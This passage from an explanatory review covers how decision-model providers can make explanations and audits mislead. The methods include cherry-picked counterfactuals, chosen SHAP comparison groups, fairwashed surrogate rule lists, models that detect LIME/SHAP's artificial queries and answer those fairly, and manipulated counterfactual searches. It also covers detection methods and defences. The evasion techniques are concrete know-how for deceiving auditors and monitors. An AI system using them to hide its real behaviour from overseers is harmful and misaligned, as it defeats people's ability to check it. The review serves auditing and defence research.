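| 3 | €26,000 | woman | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | man | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
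| 5 | €30,000 | man | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

The lender's rule is to change as few features as possible. Under that rule, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. Suppose it sends her option 3 instead, so she learns that she needed to earn €1,000 more, have a permanent job and be a year older. This is true, and she may find it more useful. But it ranks third under the lender's own rule, so the lender has cherry-picked.

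The definition doesn't depend on motives or on what the explanation leaves out. Options 4 and 5 would also count as cherry-picking, although both mention gender. So could the explanation from a lender that innocently ran its program once, if its rule allowed any seed and another seed would have found a better explanation. But a lender that had always ranked by distance would send option 3 without cherry-picking, and the applicant would know just as little about the role of her gender. The definition therefore covers whether a provider followed its rule, not whether the rule was a good one, and Hinns and colleagues explicitly leave the rule's fairness aside.

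### Naming the rule afterwards

An auditor normally learns the rule from the provider, which can choose what to disclose after it has seen the options. Suppose that the lender in the example wants to send option 3 and looks for a rule that puts it first. Ordinary distance does so. The lender rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five options is 0 and the highest is 1, and it counts a change of gender or job type as 1. The distances for options 1 and 3 are then:

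- Option 1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044, from the higher income and the change of gender.
- Option 3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, from the higher income, the permanent job and the extra year.

The change of gender in option 1 counts exactly as much as the change of job in option 3, so they cancel out. Option 3 ranks ahead because a rise of €1,000 and one year of age together count for less than a rise of €3,000. The gap is less than 2%, but any gap is enough to decide the ranking.

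Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, meaning that the provider withholds the rule it really used, or some of the options it tried, so that its choice appears to follow the rule it discloses. Distance is a reasonable rule, and it can be better than counting changes, which left three of the five options tied. Its use here is deceptive because the lender chose the rule after looking at the options, and the explanation doesn't show this.

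A request from the user can have the same effect as a new rule. If the applicant had asked for changes she could make herself, the lender could have removed options 1, 4 and 5, since all three change her gender. It could then have sent option 2 or 3 and given her request as the reason.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested three levels of access, beginning with an auditor who receives the model, the code, the seeds and the stated rule. They simulated a provider using one model trained on the Adult data, and ran DiCE with ten seeds to get ten candidate explanations per person. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

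The provider's stated rule affected how easily the auditor could catch this. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor reran the code for ten people and found that some reported explanations weren't the best available. When it claimed to change as few features as possible, the same check on ten people found no discrepancy. Among the first 100 people, eight had received an explanation strictly worse than the best one. Counting changed features gives whole numbers, so ties are common, and the provider could usually replace an explanation that mentioned sex with an equally short one that didn't.

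If 8% of all cases contain a discrepancy, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of finding none. Checking 36 would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. A larger audit would probably have caught this provider, but not one that had searched for a rule to fit all its choices or had deleted its unwanted runs. With full access, the auditor can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanations, but not that the provider tried nothing else.

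At the second level, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds or the model. She can prove cherry-picking by finding one available explanation that ranks higher than the reported one, but to rule it out she has to check every explanation that could have come up, and a random program may always produce a new one on the next run. She might instead check whether the reported explanations are suspiciously poor, since a provider that avoids certain features has fewer good ones to choose from.

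Hinns and colleagues found that this test fails in practice. They ran DiCE with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, once with every feature open to change and once with the sensitive ones locked. Each run explained the same 500 decisions. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the locked run changed fewer features on average than the open run with the same seed, so it scored better on sparsity, the usual measure of how short explanations are. This can happen because their version of DiCE swaps in values from other people, first for one feature and then for more, and stops at the first success, so locking some features can prevent useless changes.

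In the other 75 pairs, the locked run did no better, so the effect of locking is probably detectable across many seeds. But a provider reports one run, and an auditor who doesn't know the seed can't tell whether a slightly poor score comes from locked features or an unlucky seed. Switching to another version of DiCE changed the scores more than switching seeds did.

An auditor who can query the model could ignore the explanations and test it directly, as in the previous section, by changing the applicant's sex to see whether the decision changes. Bordt and colleagues argue for this kind of testing in general, but it wouldn't show that the provider had misled anyone.

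At the third level, an auditor has only the explanations, perhaps because rejected applicants have pooled their letters or given them to a journalist. If the model, the method and the rule could be anything, some combination of them would make any given letter the best one. Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking in this situation.

The letters can help if the provider has said that its model is simple. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, which adds up a fixed number of points for each feature. The bank tells a woman that a higher income would have got her approved, and tells a man that a lower income would have got him approved. In a linear model, extra income must move every applicant's score in the same direction, so the bank's claim is false. This check could be useful because many retail banks use linear scorecards. But it exposes a false description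 of the model and doesn't identify the explanation that the bank withheld. Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules fixed in advance would do more good than detection afterwards.

### How the comparison group removes a cause

A provider can make the score for sex zero in a feature attribution by choosing the comparison group, the set of people SHAP compares the applicant with. Feature attributions seem safer than counterfactuals because they score every feature and a missing row would be obvious, but this method leaves the row for sex in place.

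Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write the calculation in a form that makes the role of this group clear. Let f be the model, x the applicant and R a person from the comparison group. For any set of features S, build a composite person who has the applicant's values for the features in S and R's values for all the others. The worth of S is the model's average output for these composites, minus its average output for the group:

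v(S) = E[f(x on S, R elsewhere)] − E[f(R)]

Adding feature i to a set S of other features changes the set's worth by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The SHAP value of i is a weighted average of these changes over every such set.

Suppose that everyone in the comparison group has the same sex as the applicant. Adding sex to S then replaces R's sex with an identical value, which leaves every composite person unchanged. So v(S ∪ {sex}) − v(S) = 0 for every S, and the attribution to sex, which is an average of these differences, is exactly zero. This holds for any model f, including one that refuses every woman who applies.

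For example, a model might compute a score as 600, plus 2 points for each thousand of income, minus 40 if the applicant is a woman. A woman who earns 30 thousand then gets 600 + 60 − 40 = 620. We can compare her with four groups, each with a mean income of 40 thousand.

| Comparison group | Group's mean score | Her score minus the mean | Attributed to income | Attributed to sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
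| Men only | 680 | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Half women | 660 | −40 | −20 | −20 |
| 90% women | 644 | −24 | −20 | −4 |
| Women only | 640 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Income always gets 2 × (30 − 40) = −20. Replacing a man's sex with the applicant's lowers the score by 40 points, and replacing a woman's changes nothing, so if the share of women in the group is p, the attribution to sex is −40 × (1 − p). Sex matters as much as income against the mixed group but seems not to matter at all against women only, although the model, the applicant and the 40-point penalty are the same. In every row, the attributions add up exactly to the difference between her score and the group's mean, so checking the sum won't reveal anything. A group that is 90% women would look less suspicious than one that excludes men, and it would still cut the attribution to sex to a tenth of what it is against men only.

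The same thing happens in an example from Merrick and Taly. A removals company's model recommends every man and no woman, and it doesn't use lifting ability. In the data, 90% of people are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, being male gets an attribution of 0.10 when he is compared with the people in the data, but 0.50 when he is compared with a group that is half men. The original formulation of SHAP averages only over people who share the feature values already included. It gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because anyone who lifts well must be a man in this data. A reader would conclude that the model relies equally on both.

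The zero in the women-only row is correct for the question of why this applicant scored lower than other women, and a bank could defend it as a comparison with similar customers. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) sensibly recommends choosing the comparison group to fit the question, and adds that readers need access to the group to interpret the values. An applicant who sees "sex: 0" without that information will probably conclude that her sex made no difference.

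How much this matters depends on who picks the group. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as the data resemble those that trained the model, and that the danger comes from heavily skewed or manipulated samples. That is reasonable for large samples chosen honestly, although the reruns by Hwang and colleagues suggest that samples of 100 are often too small to produce a stable order of features. But the argument offers no protection against a provider that wants a skewed sample. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) showed on the Adult data that a biased sample can shrink the attribution to gender.

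Choosing the comparison group by sex also weakens the attribution to proxies for sex. Suppose a model does not use sex as an input but takes 40 points off for part-time work, which 60% of women and 20% of men in the data do. For a woman who works part-time, the attribution to part-time work is −24 when she is compared with a group that is half women, but only −16 when she is compared with women alone, because more women work part-time. This hides only part of the disparity, so someone who wanted to hide all of it would have to target the proxies too. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* includes an early version of such an attack, which shrinks the combined attribution to gender, relationship and marital status.

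## What is fairwashing, and how closely can a fair-looking substitute imitate an unfair model?

Counterfactuals and feature attributions describe the provider's real model, even if selectively. A surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the real one, and it gives some people a different answer than the real model does. Auditors tolerate some disagreement because a simple model can't copy a complicated one exactly. They usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree. But fidelity doesn't depend on which cases the surrogate gets wrong, so a provider can choose errors that make an unfair model look fair.

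Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and built a program, LaundryML, to show that fairwashing works. They imagined a company that faces complaints from a group of customers (the "suing group") and has to explain its decisions. In their view, European law didn't precisely define a valid explanation, so the company could look for a surrogate fairer than the model it was meant to explain.

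### How LaundryML works

LaundryML produces rule lists, which are if-then rules applied in order. The first rule that fits the applicant gives the decision, and a default applies if none fits.

The program measures unfairness by the demographic parity gap, |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|, where ŷ = 1 is a positive prediction, such as an approval, and s marks which of two groups a person belongs to. If a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants, the gap is 0.20.

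LaundryML first runs the black box on everyone in the suing group and records the decisions. It then searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

(1 − β) × misc + β × unfairness + λK

where misc is the share of recorded decisions that the list gets wrong and K is the number of rules. The setting λ penalises long lists, and β controls how much fidelity the program will give up for a smaller gap. With β at zero, this is an ordinary search for a good surrogate. Once it has the best list, the program bans one of the conditions used in that list and searches again, and it does the same for each of the other conditions. It continues in this way until it has 50 lists, and the company picks the one it likes.

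The researchers tested this on the Adult census records and ProPublica's records of offenders in Florida. Both black boxes were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. From the lists they generated, the researchers kept those with at most half the black box's gap and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| | Adult | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | income above $50,000 | reoffending within two years |
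| Protected attribute | gender | race |
| Gap of the black box | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gap of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of the protected attribute in the black box | 2nd | 5th |
| Its rank in the rule list | last | 13th |

The Adult result is more worrying because the rule list more than halves the gap and still matches the black box's decisions nine times out of ten. The ProPublica list differs from the black box on one decision in four, so an auditor who insisted on 90% fidelity would have rejected it. On the Adult data, Aïvodji and colleagues also found usable lists for three other types of black box and three other measures of fairness.

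LaundryML also produced explanations for single decisions. For each rejected person from the disadvantaged group, it selected the tenth of the suing group most similar to that person and looked for a rule list with a small gap among those neighbours. The test covered 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 black people in the ProPublica data. With β at 0.9, it found a list with no gap for each woman. For the ProPublica cases, it always found a list with at most half the black box's gap.

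These success rates are high partly because the list has to match the black box only for the one person who complained. A rule that refuses everyone in the neighbourhood would match her refusal, and it would have no gap between the two groups because it refuses everyone in both. An auditor could expose such a rule by checking it against the neighbours' real decisions, but a single applicant doesn't know those decisions.

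In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the suing group, so a fairwashed list might have failed when new complaints came in. Later work by the same researchers found that such surrogates generalise to new people, so a company could keep using one to justify further unfair decisions. It also found that fairwashing transfers between black boxes, which means a surrogate built from one model's predictions can be used to make another model look fair.

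### What a fair appearance costs in fidelity

Fidelity offers little protection because a surrogate can hide a large gap in approval rates by changing only a few decisions. Suppose that a fifth of the bank's applicants are black, and that it approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of black ones. A surrogate could copy every decision except that it also approves another 20% of all black applicants. Both groups would then have a 60% approval rate, and the surrogate would differ from the bank's decisions for only 4% of all applicants, so its fidelity would be 96%.

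To reduce the gap by d, a surrogate must disagree with the model in at least w × d of all cases, where w is the smaller group's share of the people. Since w is at most a half, the same reductions could have been achieved by losing no more than 3.6 percentage points of fidelity on the Adult data and 4.5 on the ProPublica data. The actual lists lost 9.2 and 25.2 points. Most of their errors therefore probably came from the simplicity of rule lists. A rule list built without fairwashing would have made many of the same errors, so an auditor can't recognise a fairwashed list by its fidelity alone.

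A surrogate that is wrong in 2% of cases can misstate the gap between two groups by at most 4 percentage points if the groups are equal in size, but by up to 40 points if one group makes up 5% of the people. A fixed fidelity requirement therefore protects large groups much better than small ones.

Slightly unfair models are the easiest to fairwash, since there is less unfairness to hide. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for audits of language models, where researchers now also use the term fairwashing. A provider can also alter its answers to an auditor directly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates that changing two answers out of 400 is enough to hide a disparity of 0.01.

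How much unfairness a provider can hide depends on which surrogates exist. Hinns and colleagues note that there are often many with similar fidelity but different levels of fairness. The LaundryML group therefore later measured the risk by the range of gaps among high-fidelity surrogates. If every surrogate with 90% fidelity had a gap between 0.15 and 0.22, a bank with a true gap of 0.20 could hide very little of it, but it could hide all of it if one of those surrogates had a gap of zero.

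### A short decision tree can hide total discrimination

A provider that follows the standard procedure exactly can still fairwash if it chooses the data. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank that lends to elves only if they earn more than 10 coins a month and never lends to ogres. A regulator asks for a decision tree, a flowchart of questions, fitted to a sample of decisions that the bank supplies. To keep the tree readable, the regulator looks only at the first few levels, assuming that the important questions come first.

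The usual algorithm starts with the question that sorts the cases into the purest groups. One measure of purity is the Gini index, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of approvals in a group. It is 0 if everyone in the group gets the same decision and 0.5 if half are approved. The sample has six elves and four ogres, and half of each species are high earners, so the bank approves three elves.

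- If the tree asks about salary first, the five low earners are all refusals (Gini 0), and the five high earners include three approvals (Gini 0.48). The weighted average is 0.24.
- If it asks about species first, the four ogres are all refusals (Gini 0), and half of the six elves are approved (Gini 0.5). The weighted average is 0.30.

The tree splits first on the feature with the lower number, so salary comes first and species second. A regulator who reads only the first level learns that the bank lends to high earners. That level alone matches the bank's decisions in eight cases out of ten. Both approve half of the elves, but the first level also approves half of the ogres, while the bank approves none.

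The order of the questions depends on the sample. If a share e of the sample are elves, a share h are high earners, and the two are unrelated, the averages are 2eh(1 − e) for salary and 2eh(1 − h) for species. Salary comes first whenever elves are more common than high earners, so the bank can put it first by including enough elves. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that the operator can push the question about species down to any level, and that hiding the discrimination is even easier when the bank refuses only some of the ogres because of their species.

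Even an honest bank's representative sample will put the species question low in the tree if ogres really are a small minority of applicants. A low position in the tree is poor evidence that a feature is unimportant, so a regulator should choose the sample and also ask for a tree that splits on species first.

### Leaving race out of a bail model

LaundryML reduces the gap that an auditor would calculate from the surrogate, but the surrogate can still include gender or race. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) instead set their software to keep chosen features out of the explanation, then tested whether people trusted the model. Of the early studies, this is the closest to asking a system for an explanation "without race".

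They divide features into desired ones, which users expect to see in an explanation; prohibited ones, which users expect not to see; and ambivalent ones, which users don't mind either way. In their simplest example, everyone has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The black box approves people when x₂ ≥ 0, but x₂ is prohibited, so the explanation is that it approves people when x₁ ≥ 0. This matches every decision, so its fidelity is 100%, although it omits the real cause. To find the difference, an auditor would have to invent a person whose two features differ, as with the perfect proxies that Sonna and Grastien studied.

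Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so a second theorem limits the loss of fidelity. Suppose the best readable surrogate disagrees with the black box in 2% of cases, and the best complex model without race disagrees with it in 3%. If that complex model is no harder to explain without race than with it, some readable surrogate without race disagrees with the black box in at most 2 + 2 × 3 = 8% of cases. In practice the loss can be much smaller.

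Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE, a program that explains a model with two levels of if-then rules. The outer rules describe a type of case, and the inner rules give the model's decisions for cases of that type. They removed every candidate rule that contained a prohibited feature, and scored explanations higher for including desired features, even if the black box didn't use them. The resulting explanation can leave out a real cause of a decision and add a false one.

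They tested this on bail decisions, in which American judges decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial. The data covered about 32,000 defendants and 37 features. The researchers asked 47 law students with some familiarity with bail which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students put race and gender at the top of the prohibited list, and previous jail terms and missed court dates at the top of the desired list. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it to some of the participants.

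Forty-one of the students each saw one description, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Description | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
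| Third explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that the third explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than seeing the model itself did. With only about ten people per description, that ratio is very imprecise. The 9.1% is probably one person out of eleven, and a second person would have halved the ratio. The effect of leaving out race and gender is still too large to put down to luck, and participants' reasons also centred on those two features. The difference between 70% and 88%, however, is only one or two people, so we can't really tell from the study whether adding the desired features helped. The researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning evidently did little to protect them.

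A participant with the data could have found the problem by counting the explanation's predictions for each racial group. The third explanation differs from the model's prediction for only 1.8% of defendants, so it has to reproduce most of any large racial gap in the model's predictions. If the smaller group made up 30% of defendants, the explanation could misstate the gap by at most 6 points. Leaving out race misleads people who only read the rules, but a provider has to change the predictions as well, as LaundryML does, to mislead someone who applies the rules to each group and compares the results.

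The remaining six students could question the model through MUSE, which can show how a model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to settle anything, but the result is encouraging for user-steered explanations, because users can restore race to an explanation with the same software that a provider can use to leave it out.

A provider can also mislead people by padding an explanation. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), online participants saw explanations of a discriminatory model with one of three amounts of padding. Every part was correct, but the padding didn't help participants judge whether the model was fair. The study concludes that padding leads people to support such models without justification.

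### Comparing a surrogate's errors between groups

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed FRAUD-Detect, the first method for detecting fairwashed surrogates. The auditor already has the complainants' data and the decisions they received, and the company must let her run its surrogate on the same data. She doesn't need access to the black box.

A surrogate that closes a gap has to make different kinds of mistakes in the two groups. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The table compares two surrogates, each with 90% fidelity.

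| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in group A | 58% | 50% |
| Approval rate in group B | 42% | 50% |
| Gap | 16 points | 0 |
| Share of the bank's approvals that it also approves, A and B | 90% and 90% | 83% and 100% |
| Share of the bank's refusals that it approves, A and B | 10% and 10% | 0% and 17% |

Comparing fidelity between the groups would not expose the fairwashing, because both surrogates match the model's decisions for 90% of each group. The surrogates differ in the direction of their errors. The fairwashed one wrongly refuses people in group A and wrongly approves people in group B. FRAUD-Detect calculates these error rates for each group, measures how far apart they are using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

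The table also illustrates the paper's impossibility result. The honest surrogate shows a gap of 16 points, while the true gap is 20. When a surrogate has the same error rates in both groups, its gap equals the true gap multiplied by T − F, where T is the share of real approvals it reproduces and F is the share of real refusals it turns into approvals. In the table, the surrogate's gap is 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16. Only a perfect copy has T − F = 1, so even an honest surrogate makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer. The proof excludes surrogates that overstate the gap, since no provider would want one. The result means that auditors can't eliminate fairwashing altogether by demanding honest surrogates, though it doesn't rule out detecting deliberate fairwashing.

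But they have to choose a threshold, which is difficult. On the ProPublica data (which this paper calls COMPAS), halving the gap of a decision tree that imitated a random forest made the divergence four times as large. The signal was much weaker on records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. For decision trees imitating one type of black box, the average divergence was 0.035 with light fairwashing and 0.034 with heavy. The true gap in that case was only 0.07, which left little to hide or detect.

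Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a provider that knows about the detector and looks for the surrogate with the smallest gap that still has good fidelity and a divergence below the detector's threshold. For one model trained on the ProPublica data, with a true gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let the provider present a surrogate with no gap at all. With a threshold of 0.1, the provider could only reduce the gap to 0.107. The researchers call the detector robust based on such results, but the provider could still hide half of the gap. A threshold of 0.1 would also cause many alarms, since surrogates of the same kind with only light fairwashing had an average divergence of 0.101.

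The experiments used a random sixth of each dataset as the suing group. Real complainants would mostly be people who were refused, so the auditor would have few approvals to compare. If she had a fair sample of decisions and knew who belonged to which group, she could skip the surrogate and calculate the gap between groups in the bank's own decisions. FRAUD-Detect would then mainly provide evidence that the bank's explanation was dishonest. It can't help someone who receives an explanation of a single decision, because calculating error rates requires many cases.

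### New evasions and tests in 2025 and 2026

Calculating the gap directly works only if the decisions the auditor sees are representative, and a provider may be able to choose them. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, simulated a provider that gives an auditor 10% or 20% of its records. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher, and passes the model if the ratio is at least 0.8. A supervisor with access to all the records runs seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative.

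The provider changes the records as little as possible to improve the ratio, then draws many samples and submits one that passes all seven tests. The ratio reached 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, with either sample size. Two of these had true ratios of 0.67 and 0.69, so they needed little change. The third, on bank fraud, had a true ratio of 0.35, but only about 1% of its records had the relevant outcome, so changing a few was enough. On the Adult data, where the true ratio was 0.30, the best undetected sample reached 0.54 with 10% of the records and 0.42 with 20%. Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and advise auditors not to let the provider choose them. Their simulated supervisor could see all the records, which many real auditors can't, so providers may often be able to raise the ratio further without being detected.

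Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, also criticized fidelity, finding that surrogates can closely match a neural network's predictions and still miss what made the network more accurate than a simpler model. That study was about accuracy, not fairness, but high average fidelity can similarly hide an unfair rule that affects few people.

Another test scores an explanation by how well the features it names predict the model's decisions for similar people. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced this test, called AXE, and tried it on credit and criminal-justice models altered to favour men or white people. Attacks on LIME and SHAP had made the explanations name harmless features instead of sex or race. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the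 false ones. It would probably do worse against a close proxy for the true cause. If the two are always equal, they predict the decisions equally well, so AXE can't distinguish them.

Auditors could also ask the company to prove that the real model is fair, instead of using a surrogate. The company could keep its model secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, produced such a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Their method uses the model's parameters and some aggregate information about its inputs. It doesn't need a particular dataset, but other systems do. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines one of these, Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree is fair on a private dataset chosen by the provider. If the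 provider chose that dataset to make the model look fair, a valid proof can still be weak evidence that the model is fair to real applicants.

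## How can a model be built so that its explanations mislead?

A provider can build a model that misleads explanation programs such as LIME and SHAP even when the programs work as intended. An auditor who doesn't trust the provider's surrogate can run these programs on the real model herself, but she can still be misled, even though she chooses the settings and the comparison group and nobody edits the result.

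### A model that treats artificial people fairly

LIME and SHAP learn about a black box by asking it about people who don't exist. By default, LIME makes 5,000 such queries to explain one decision, and SHAP makes 500. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) introduced an attack that exploits this. The provider combines a biased model f, which makes the decisions it wants, with a harmless model ψ, which ignores the protected attribute. A detector guesses whether each input is a real person or an artificial one. The combined model is:

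e(x) = f(x) if the detector judges x to be real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

To build the detector, the provider runs the explanation program's procedure on its own records, labels the results as artificial and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the originals. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) explains that LIME typically adds random noise around the real case. This makes its inputs easy to recognise. For example, an altered copy of a 22-year-old applicant might have spent 25 years in the same job. The composite people that SHAP uses are more realistic.

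Suppose the imaginary bank refuses everyone from certain postcodes, and its harmless model uses only data on credit use. If the detector works, nearly all of LIME's 5,000 queries go to the harmless model, and LIME correctly reports that credit use determined the outputs it received. But the other model refused the applicant because of her postcode.

The original experiments used the German credit records, ProPublica's records of offenders and a dataset on crime in American communities. The biased models based their decisions on gender in the credit data and on race in the other two. Without the attack, LIME and SHAP both ranked the protected feature as the most important, but with it they usually gave the top rank to a meaningless "foil" feature that the harmless model used.

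The attack still worked when Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) ran it in ten experiments in *Rule of Thumb*. In nine of them, LIME or SHAP ranked the protected feature first in at most 5% of explanations. In the tenth, the protected feature came first more often than that, but still less often than the foil.

The attack can work with an imperfect detector. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on the ProPublica data with detectors of varying quality, measured by F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most artificial inputs and raises few false alarms. SHAP's explanations began to go wrong at a score of around 0.5 and got gradually worse as the score rose. LIME's did not go wrong until about 0.75, when they failed abruptly. A poor detector still has a drawback for the provider, because any real person it mistakes for an artificial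 input gets the fair decision.

### Replies to the attack

One defence is to make the artificial people more realistic. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys several versions. One draws SHAP's inputs from data close to the applicant's, another uses a program that generates plausible records, and a third fills in values that preserve the statistical relations among the features. These methods made LIME or SHAP more resistant to the original attack. But a provider that knows the procedure could train a new detector on its output, so the defence depends on how closely the artificial people resemble real ones.

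An auditor can also look for signs of the attack by checking whether the model's answers are abnormal for the inputs it received, as *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) does. This worked on several datasets, and SHAP was easier to protect than LIME. However, the auditor needs realistic records for comparison, which can be expensive to collect, and the tests didn't cover a provider that uses the attack only occasionally.

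Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, because the two methods fail at different levels of detector quality. The combination stayed reliable until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then gradually became less reliable. They didn't test it against a detector built for the combination, and such a detector may not be hard to build. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) trained a detector to recognise both LIME's and SHAP's inputs, and it fooled each method on all four of their datasets with little loss of accuracy.

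The most convincing reply uses no artificial people at all. Rawal and colleagues' method, Rule of Thumb, measures how much knowing a feature's value should change a guess about the model's decision. It fits one formula to decisions that the model has already made:

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ f_j(x_j)), summed over the features j in J.

Here C(x) is the black box's output, G is the starting guess, and f_j(x_j) is how far the value of feature j moves that guess. For yes-or-no decisions, F turns the total into a probability. The formula must give a reasonable guess for any subset J of the features, so the software hides random features during training. The most important feature for a person is the one whose f_j(x_j) has the largest absolute value.

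The attack cannot exploit Rule of Thumb, because this method uses only real cases, and the biased model makes every decision on those. In each of the same ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the protected feature first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six of the experiments it did so in all of them. The AXE test from the previous section resisted the attack because it also uses only real cases. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, two older tests, which alter features and measure how the output changes, favored a false explanation in half of their trials.

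These were easy cases, though, because the biased models relied only on the protected feature and the foils were made-up features unrelated to it. A foil closely related to the protected feature would probably be harder to rule out, as with AXE.

Rule of Thumb also measures how well an attribute predicts a model's decisions, not whether it causes them. If the bank's model uses postcode and never receives race, race may still get a high score because it helps to predict the refusals. This helps auditors find proxies, and they can include attributes that the model never receives. Rawal and colleagues did this with a résumé filter built on a commercial language model, adding race, gender and political orientation, and found that all three had negligible importance. But a high score for race would not have shown that the filter used it.

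### Making a counterfactual search miss the easy route

Counterfactual programs are vulnerable for a different reason. Many start from the applicant's record and change it in small steps, each improving a score that rewards approval and penalises distance from the original record. The search stops when no small step improves the score. It may have missed a much closer counterfactual in another direction, and where it stops can depend on exactly where it started.

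Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models whose explanations mislead auditors. The provider learns a small change, δ, along with the model. When an auditor searches the real records for changes that would get applicants approved, men and women need equally large changes. When the provider adds δ to a man's record before running the search, a much smaller change is enough to get him approved. In one example, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

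The training has two stages. In the first, the software adjusts the model and δ together so that the model is accurate, δ is small, and adding δ to the record of a refused man brings him close to approval. In the second, it fixes δ and adjusts the model for accuracy and two further goals. On unaltered records, the recommended changes should be the same size on average for both groups, which satisfies the auditor. With δ added, the recommended changes for the favoured group should be as small as possible.

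Slack and colleagues tested the attack on four search methods. In the communities data, the protected group was majority-black communities, and the good outcome was a prediction of low violent crime. In the German data, the protected group was women, and the good outcome was a prediction of low credit risk. The table shows how many times smaller the recommended changes for the favoured group became when the provider added δ.

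| Search method | Communities and crime | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| The same, with fewer changes per explanation | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Search guided by typical cases | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| DiCE | 4.5 | 2.0 |

For the first method on the communities data, the average cost was 35.7 for communities with a black majority and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. Adding δ reduced the average cost for the others to 1.8. The manipulated model was 80.9% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one. The German results are weaker and less certain, because the published average costs imply ratios between 1.6 and 3.0, which differ from those in the table. Slack and colleagues think the attack worked better on the communities data because the search could use 99 features there, compared with seven in the German data.

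The auditor can make the attack much less effective by adding random noise to each record before the search. This cut the largest gap from 20.1 to 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75%. The starting point matters a lot, because starting from the average approved case left a gap of 16.9. Smaller models were also harder to manipulate, but one with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate.

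Slack and colleagues also found that the attack weakened when the search could change fewer features, and they recommend using as few as possible. In user-steered explanations, limiting the search to a few features that people can change makes the search harder to manipulate, but it also removes race and sex from every counterfactual, as the filters in the first section do.

A search that guarantees the nearest counterfactual would avoid the conflict. Slack and colleagues measured the size of the easier change from the man's unaltered record, so that change was always available to him and the ordinary search missed it. However, exact searches can take a lot of computation on neural networks.

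The attack also assumes that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use. This is plausible because regulators often publish their tests, but Slack and colleagues didn't check whether a model trained against one method would fool another.

### Searching for a model with the right explanation

A provider can mislead by choosing among many models, without planting anything in the one it uses. Several models trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still rely on different features. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone could search through them for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give a significant result.

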